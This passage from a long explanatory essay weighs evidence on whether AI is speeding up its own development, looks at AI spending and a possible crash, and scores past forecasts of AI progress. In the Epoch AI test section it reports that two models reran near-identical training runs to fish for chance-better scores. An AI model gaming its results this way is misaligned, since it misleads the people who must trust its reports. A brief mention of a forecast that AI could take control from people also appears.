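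The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. With compute and methods contributing equally at the start, and AI causing the whole speed-up, the first two steps give:

| Speed-up of overall progress | Speed-up of better methods | Speed-up of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

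METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore allows almost anything from a useful assistant to a transformed laboratory.

The square root is another weak point because it implies that enough extra labor can always make up for scarce computing. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments and AI speeds up only the other half, even infinitely fast labor would at most double the rate of discovery. A threefold rise would require AI to make the experiments fewer or quicker as well.

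Direct measurements of researchers' productivity don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated a fourfold increase in output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted that AI was as useful as having all the staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Self-reports also deserve little weight, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

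By mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Other explanations for the jump

Part of Anthropic's speed-up may be a one-time jump from larger models. In 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year and a larger model adds 5 points once. The index would rise 20 points that year, a third more than usual, and then go back to rising 15 points a year.

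A jump alone doesn't fit the data well. Mowshowitz notes that it could fit the public models, but not the unreleased ones in METR's chart. After replotting the scores, dprkay found a good fit with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward. On that reading, progress did speed up, but by less than the headline figure for much of 2026.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not start improving faster until late 2025. If that explanation is right, progress in the best models across the industry would have sped up only once, which fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers.

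A late boost from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores rising at a faster but steady rate, as it did OpenAI's. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep increasing. One year of scores is too little to tell which is happening.

Google DeepMind's experience is also evidence against a general speed-up. Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that in October the company saw no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one above-trend model to more compute and organizational investment. But in late November, according to The News International, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the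 effect is very recent.

### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do a whole research project alone. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialized chips and asked them to invent a training method. It compared their work with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

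Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, the figure was 15 percent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People therefore had to check every result, which reduces the time such a system saves.

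Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still didn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up. This suggests that carrying out a research idea can be as hard for AI as coming up with one.

Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The problem had a clear score, the share of a performance gap that a team could close. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

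These experiments are consistent with METR's finding. A tool can speed up a person's work without being able to replace the person, and METR reports that AI can't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Epoch AI's test also covered only one invention.

### Would the loop sustain itself?

Runaway AI research would require each improvement to cause another at least as large. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that this feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, because ideas get harder to find and even a steady pace of progress takes exponentially more resources.

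In a simple model of this feedback, each gain leads to a further gain r times as large, which leads to another, and so on. The total is 1 + r + r² + … times the original gain, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1 and grows without limit if r is 1 or more. If the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak for growth without limit, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

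Naam published this in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding weakens that claim. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because a doubling of the pace doesn't amount to runaway progress, and Cotra also assumes that good ideas get harder to find. She and Naam disagree about whether AI's contribution will grow fast enough to offset that difficulty. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks would probably help settle the disagreement.

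### Slowing down on purpose

People could also end the trend even if every technical driver kept growing. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company, acting alone, had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting models to act as intended).

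If all progress stopped for six weeks, METR's time horizon would end up about 23 percent below its trend. The real effect should be much smaller, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Longer slowdowns would require action by several companies or a government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry has shared safety standards, Kahn reports. Pachocki also expects progress to depend increasingly on how well companies can monitor their models. But he sees a strong argument for training smarter models quickly to build defenses against other AI.

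In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. A US pause would leave developers in other countries free to continue, unless their governments agreed to one too.

A deliberate slowdown could look just like a technical plateau on a chart of public models. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so its public scores could stay flat while its unreleased models keep getting better.

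## If AI share prices and spending collapse, what happens to the technology?

A shortage of money could slow AI far more than one company's six-week delay could, and investors are already nervous. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, almost 12 percent below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On December 4, they lost another 6.4 percent and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 (梁, 2026, *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售*).

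Yet Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By December 4 its shares were trading about 45 percent above the offer price, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Even the chip index ended November up 33 percent for the year, because it had risen so far before its June peak.

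The falls had several causes, not all related to demand for AI. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) cites worries about financing, returns on AI spending and the Democrats' midterm victory, which could slow data center construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity the US is expected to add in 2028. Pauses would hurt chip sellers but make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable. Separately, Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing after finding that senior managers had not reported relationships as its conflict-of-interest policy requires, according to 梁.

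### Who pays for the data centers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

Profits from their other businesses no longer cover this spending comfortably. The four companies' free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending) fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, so they had to use savings or raise money.

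In June, Ed Zitron (2026), one of the industry's harshest critics, estimated in *AI Is Slowing Down* that lenders were providing barely $250 billion of data center debt a year. That is about a third of the four companies' planned spending, although other companies borrow some of that debt. A full count is difficult because big companies often lease data centers that other investors own. Fitzgerald reports that Meta, for example, is putting up 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them.

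Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. Google planned to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud services and chips, according to news reports that Zitron cites. Anthropic can use Google's investment to pay for those services and chips. Google then reports the payments as revenue, and can also report a gain on its stake if investors value Anthropic more highly.

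Google's money would cover at most a fifth of that commitment, so Anthropic has to get the rest, at least $160 billion, from customers and other investors. The deal is not a sham if the customers are real, but it increases Google's risk. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its investment at the same time.

### How much revenue would justify the spending

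Google expects its servers and network equipment, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure, to last six years. It expects its data centers, the other 35 percent, to last between 7 and 40. Suppose that the same split applies to $730 billion of spending by all four companies, that the buildings last 20 years, and that investors want a return of 10 percent a year. The cost can then be spread over the life of the equipment, like the payments on a loan:

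yearly cost = price × r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return and n is the life in years. The servers cost $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion. If electricity, staff and other expenses use up half of all revenue, the spending of 2026 alone requires about $280 billion of revenue a year. The figure rises quickly if chips lose their value sooner:

| Life of the chips | Yearly cost of chips and buildings | Yearly revenue needed |
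|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $139 billion | $280 billion |
| 4 years | $180 billion | $360 billion |
| 3 years | $221 billion | $440 billion |

In 2023 David Cahn, the investor who calls the spending unsustainable, published a simpler way to estimate how much revenue the chips must bring in. He doubled what companies spend on Nvidia's chips to include the rest of the data center, then doubled the total so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion comes to $463 billion a year. By Cahn's method, a year's worth of chips would need to bring in about $1.85 trillion over their lifetime, or about $310 billion a year if they last six years.

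OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $118 billion, well under half of that. Forlini reports that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, though this is an informal measure that extends a short period's sales to a full year. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

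The comparison is rough. It leaves out the money big technology companies earn from AI in their own products, and it includes some spending on ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. In the other direction, it leaves out spending by other companies and everything built before 2026.

Revenue growth matters more than the current gap. The next table assumes that the four companies spend $1 trillion a year from 2027, that chips last six years, and that the two AI developers' combined revenue doubles every year.

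| End of year | Yearly revenue needed | Yearly revenue if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $280 billion | $120 billion |
| 2027 | $660 billion | $240 billion |
| 2028 | $1,040 billion | $470 billion |
| 2029 | $1,420 billion | $940 billion |
| 2030 | $1,800 billion | $1,890 billion |

Revenue would catch up only at the end of 2030, and investors would have to fund the shortfall until then. If revenue instead grew 50% a year, it would reach only a third of the necessary amount by that date.

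The two companies have recently grown faster than doubling every year. Their combined annualized revenue has grown more than fourfold from about $25 billion in late 2025. But OpenAI's revenue, which grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters, has been flat for two months since, about 20 percent below its internal expectations. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and they can cut their spending much faster than subscribers on yearly contracts can.

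OpenAI also loses far more money than Anthropic. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, about 3 percent of its revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

### Zitron's case and the replies to it

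Zitron argues that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts with 190 gigawatts of planned data centers and uses Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt. Zitron puts the total cost at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, but multiplying his inputs gives $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion.

The higher total makes the plans look even less affordable, but it also makes them less likely to go ahead. Zitron thinks lenders would have to provide $500 billion to $1 trillion of debt a year, when banks already worry about having too much of it. Even at $1 trillion a year, the full plan would take 15 to 19 years to fund. Companies will probably cancel or delay much of it, and they won't need revenue to cover the cost of data centers they don't build.

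Zitron also wrote that Anthropic must reach its projected revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for about $375 billion of computing commitments. Revenue would need to grow about 37 percent a year from its third-quarter rate, which looks achievable for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in the past year. But its commitments have since grown to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's account of its November filing. That is 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so the commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing fast.

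People who reject the bubble case reply that customers want more computing power than anyone can supply. By October 2026 the price of renting it was rising. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) concludes from October's results that demand for AI is strong and spending on it is "monstrous".

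Anthropic's third quarter fits both sides' accounts. The company spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which suggests it needed more than it had arranged in advance. That expense turned its profit into a loss.

The shortage is good evidence that chips installed today will be used, but much weaker evidence about chips that arrive in 2029, when supply will be larger. Some of today's demand also depends on investors, because OpenAI spends much more than its customers pay it. OpenAI is having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, and if investors stopped funding its losses, it would have to buy less computing power.

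### What happened after earlier crashes

Cahn thinks the technology is stronger than ever, even though the spending can't last. He invests in young AI companies, which could rent computing power cheaply after a crash, so he has an incentive to see a crash as survivable. But two of the largest investment crashes in history support his view.

In the 1840s, British investors rushed to buy shares in new railway companies, and Parliament authorized far more lines than the companies could afford to build. About a third of those lines never opened. In the late 1990s, investors did much the same with internet companies and the networks that carried their traffic.

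| | British railways | The internet |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | About two thirds, 1845 to 1850 | 78 percent on the Nasdaq, 2000 to 2002 |
| Use at the peak | About 30 million journeys in 1845 | About 400 million users in 2000 |
| Use at the bottom | Almost 70 million journeys in 1850 | More than 600 million users in 2002 |
| Use later | About 150 million journeys in 1860 | About 1 billion users in 2005 |

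The telecom networks stayed in service after their owners went bankrupt. Global Crossing, which had laid fiber-optic cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, though investors had once valued the whole company at more than $40 billion. Owners who paid so little could charge low prices and still make money. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that American internet traffic roughly doubled every year through the crash.

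Expansion slowed sharply after earlier crashes. Railway companies in Britain and Ireland opened more than 1,100 miles of line in 1848 but fewer than 300 in 1851. American telecom companies cut their capital spending by about half between 2000 and 2003. Investors waited many years to recover, and the Nasdaq did not pass its 2000 peak until 2015.

People remember railways and the internet because they succeeded, so these cases don't show that every technology survives a crash. Shares in 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers, fell more than 90 percent between early 2014 and early 2016. The company stopped making its home printer, and home 3D printing never became common. Few households had ever used a 3D printer regularly, whereas passengers already depended on trains in 1845. AI is closer to the railways in this respect, because ChatGPT alone has far more weekly users than the internet had users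 in 2000.

But AI's equipment loses its value much sooner. Railway track and optical fiber can last for decades, so later owners had time to find uses for them. Most of the money for AI goes into chips, which lose value even while they still work. If new chips do 40 percent more calculation per unit of energy each year, then after six years they do about 7.5 times as much (1.4⁶), and an old chip may not be worth its electricity bill. After a crash, computing would therefore be cheap for a few years, but then the remaining buildings and power connections would need new chips. If the crash also slowed chip development, the old chips would stay useful for longer.

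### How a crash would reach AI users

Companies that borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out would probably fail first. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record in November, according to Reuters. After a bankruptcy, lenders or new owners would still want income from the chips, so they would rent them out, probably for less. That could make existing models cheaper to run.

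AI developers that lose money would have to cut costs. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years without new investors if its losses stopped growing. More than nine in ten weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI could reduce its losses by limiting free use, giving free users a weaker model or showing them more advertisements. The number of users might then fall sharply, as people who believe AI is a fad expect, but the models would be as capable as before.

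Existing AI models would survive a collapse. A bankrupt developer's best models would be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer would have good reason to keep selling access to them. Models whose files are already public would stay available even if their developers failed.

Other parts of the economy would be less safe. The Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that AI investment equaled 3.6 percent of gross domestic product, compared with 1.1 percent for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003. A deep recession would also reduce what companies could pay for AI.

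### How much slower AI would improve

New models would suffer most, because larger training runs need new chips. A rough estimate can start from the recent yearly gains of fourfold from training compute and threefold from better methods, or twelvefold together. If capability rises by the same amount each time this combined total doubles, then:

pace compared with today = (ln compute growth + ln gain from methods)/ln 12

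| After the crash | Compute growth per year | Gain from methods per year | Pace compared with today | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 4 times | 3 times | 100% | 4 months |
| Spending keeps growing, but more slowly | 2 times | 3 times | 72% | 5 to 6 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4 times | 2 times | 41% | 10 months |
| Training compute stops growing | None | 2 times | 28% | 14 months |

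The third row assumes that each year's new chips do 40 percent more calculation per dollar than the previous year's. The last two rows assume that methods improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute for experiments and some would lose their jobs. The last column assumes that METR's time horizon keeps its present relationship with capability.

If spending stopped growing for three years, AI would end up about 21 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Even in the worst case in the table, AI would keep improving, but more slowly.

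The slowdown could be milder than this, because developers could move chips from free users to training, or buy cheap computing power from bankrupt companies. It could also be worse if most better methods work only at large scale, because cutting off new chips would then also remove much of the gain from those methods. Progress could nearly stop until investors returned.

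## How have past predictions about AI progress fared?

Funding for AI has collapsed twice, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. These periods, known as AI winters, are the best historical support for the idea that AI will revert to the mean. Both came after researchers promised too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 39 years later.

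### What the AI winters took away

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact researchers had promised. He largely blamed "combinatorial explosion". Many programs of the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 sequences, but a 15-step problem has a million billion. Programs that did well on small puzzles therefore failed on most real problems.

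Britain ended AI research funding at all but a few universities. DARPA, the US military research agency, also cut back and canceled a speech recognition program at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, but later researchers reduced the problem he described with faster computers and programs that learn which steps are worth trying.

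In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One, XCON, checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers and saved the company tens of millions of dollars. But people had to write and revise thousands of rules by hand, and the systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Many companies ran these systems on Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language for AI. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. DARPA soon cut its AI spending again, and many AI companies closed.

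In both winters investment fell, companies failed and progress slowed, but existing programs worked as well as before. Researchers also kept finding better methods. They did much of the work behind expert systems during the first winter. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the procedure that developers still use to train neural networks, including today's language models. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading several million American checks a day.

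Far more people depend on AI now than in the 1970s and 1980s. Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, and the whole AI industry had sales of a few billion dollars a year at most. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualized revenue of about $118 billion, and ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. In the 1970s a few government agencies could stop most AI research by canceling grants, but today customers' payments would keep some of it going.

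### Four claims that progress was ending

To score a prediction, we need to know what result would have made it correct. People who say that AI has reached a plateau often don't specify one.

In March 2022, Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that making neural networks bigger would not make them reliable or truthful, and that developers should combine them with explicit rules and logic. Marcus gave no date or test for this prediction, but as a claim about what models could do, it failed quickly. GPT-4 came out a year later, and time horizons have since grown from about four minutes to about a working week.

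Marcus's claim has held up better as a claim about reliability. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, and the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time barely rose between March and October 2026. His advice also looks good in mathematics, where AI's recent results rely heavily on proof checkers that apply explicit logical rules. But he underestimated how far AI would get in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast such advances in July 2025, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, OpenAI published its model's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

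In November 2024, several news organizations reported that larger models were disappointing the companies that trained them. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from initial training had leveled off. The reports were largely right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew from its service for developers within months. But people who took them as a forecast for AI in general were wrong, because reinforcement learning was already producing large gains. The disappointment with larger models was also temporary, since scores jumped in 2026 with Anthropic's larger Mythos models.

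GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That was 1.5 times the horizon of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, and about 34 times GPT-4's. Many commentators still took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled. It was no great leap, and ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. But it looked like a small step because the improvement since GPT-4 had been spread over several releases.

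Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they warned that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to adopt this view. A weak model can also be an exception. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) found Claude Opus 5 a step back from Opus 4.6, but considered Opus 5.5 good again.

Zitron's *AI Is Slowing Down*, from June 2026, is mainly about money. Nobody can score its test of $3 trillion in AI revenue until the end of 2030. Some evidence since June favors him. OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now, and the number of chatbot users is growing more slowly. But progress in the models' capabilities has not slowed on either the ECI or METR's time horizons.

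### Optimists misjudged how quickly things would change

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. AI did become good at finding some diseases in scans, and American regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for this purpose. Yet American hospitals offered a record number of training positions in radiology in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to take, and answer for mistakes. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

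Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla started its first small service in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so the technology worked, but it spread city by city. *The Overestimate* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known skeptic, has checked his 2018 predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI every year, and that even his pessimistic predictions were too optimistic.

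Predictions from AI companies have been closer, but still too early. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code at 80 percent, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Todd suggests that when a company leader predicts something in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

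Anthropic has made a bolder prediction, that "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known optimistic forecast and the easiest to check. It described in detail how AI might take over its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later.

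The AI Futures Project has since graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the real pace at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's, or about 75 percent if individual predictions are averaged instead of categories. In August 2026 the project revised the figure to 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, events that the scenario places 12 months after its start would happen after 16 months.

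The group is grading its own predictions, and the result depends on which ones it counts. But it reports clear misses. China has not merged its AI companies' projects into one national effort, and AI has not become as prominent an issue in opinion surveys as the scenario predicted. The scenario also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. An earlier optimistic forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), overestimated revenue. He sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* cites about $60 billion in March 2026 as the most generous estimate.

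Daniel Kokotajlo has a longer record than most forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor credit his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with predicting the technology with eerie accuracy, but not its effects on society. Hinton and Musk were also wrong mainly about how quickly a working technology would change the world.

### Forecasts that gave numbers

Numerical forecasts are easier to score, and most of the recent ones were too low. Todd compared what happened with forecasts from superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI researchers and himself.

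| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
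| Annualized revenue of frontier AI companies at the end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | About $118 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic so far |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made some of his errors by betting on regression to the mean. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. This was a reasonable hedge, but it led to large errors because the two trends diverge quickly. Over two years, time horizons that double every seven months grow about 11-fold, while those that double every four months grow 64-fold.

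The forecasts in the table are not a neutral sample, because Todd chose which ones to discuss and had already argued that very capable AI could arrive by 2030. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. On January 14, 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up. She gave a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

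The November figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is well above the median of her first forecast, though at the edge of its range, and well below her second guess. METR has changed its tasks since then and the year isn't over, but so far her second guess looks less accurate than her first forecast.

In August Cotra also scored ten of her predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). For each of five kinds of work, she had named a task that she gave AI an 80 percent chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20 percent chance. AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and she was unsure whether it could organize a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she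 had expected. But she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which favors AI.

Even specialists who make cautious one-year forecasts are often wrong. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project now expects much faster progress than it did in the summer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

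Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). In August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They then tried several methods:

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
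- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027.
- Extrapolating what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

These dates are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The February date is the weakest because it comes from a model under which the present situation was very unlikely, which is a reason to doubt either the model or the estimate of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

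In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but then grew doubtful. He thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. One model of AI research suggests that doubling the usual growth rate of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even without more help from AI.

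Tadepalli also tested the claim that AI makes researchers seven times faster. If that were true, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models, but he doubts its staff would agree. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Finally, he argues that METR's evidence covers only AI research. AI could become excellent at such research and still lack the data to master other professions.

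Others have moved toward the AI Futures Project's position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. *Lab vs. Life* explains that, in their argument, change happens in four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organizations and laws change to make good use of them. The last step can take decades. Almost 20 years after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving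 machines in American factories, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings to benefit.

The evidence so far fits parts of this view. ChatGPT gained a billion weekly users much faster than electricity reached a billion people, but only 15 percent of American workers use AI daily in their jobs. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and he sees no clear evidence that users are better off. He expects the same elsewhere because nobody can fully specify the work that falls between tasks, so people will still have to do it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan concedes that AI could one day break this pattern by improving itself.

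The AI Futures Project's forecast will be easy to score at the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor's will take much longer to score, because a few years of slow change at work could mean either that AI is a normal technology or that it is an extraordinary one that companies have only begun to use. Neither group predicts that models will stop improving.

### What a run of failed plateau predictions is worth

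The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for predicting from a run of successes. If something has happened in each of the past n years, and we know nothing else about it, then:

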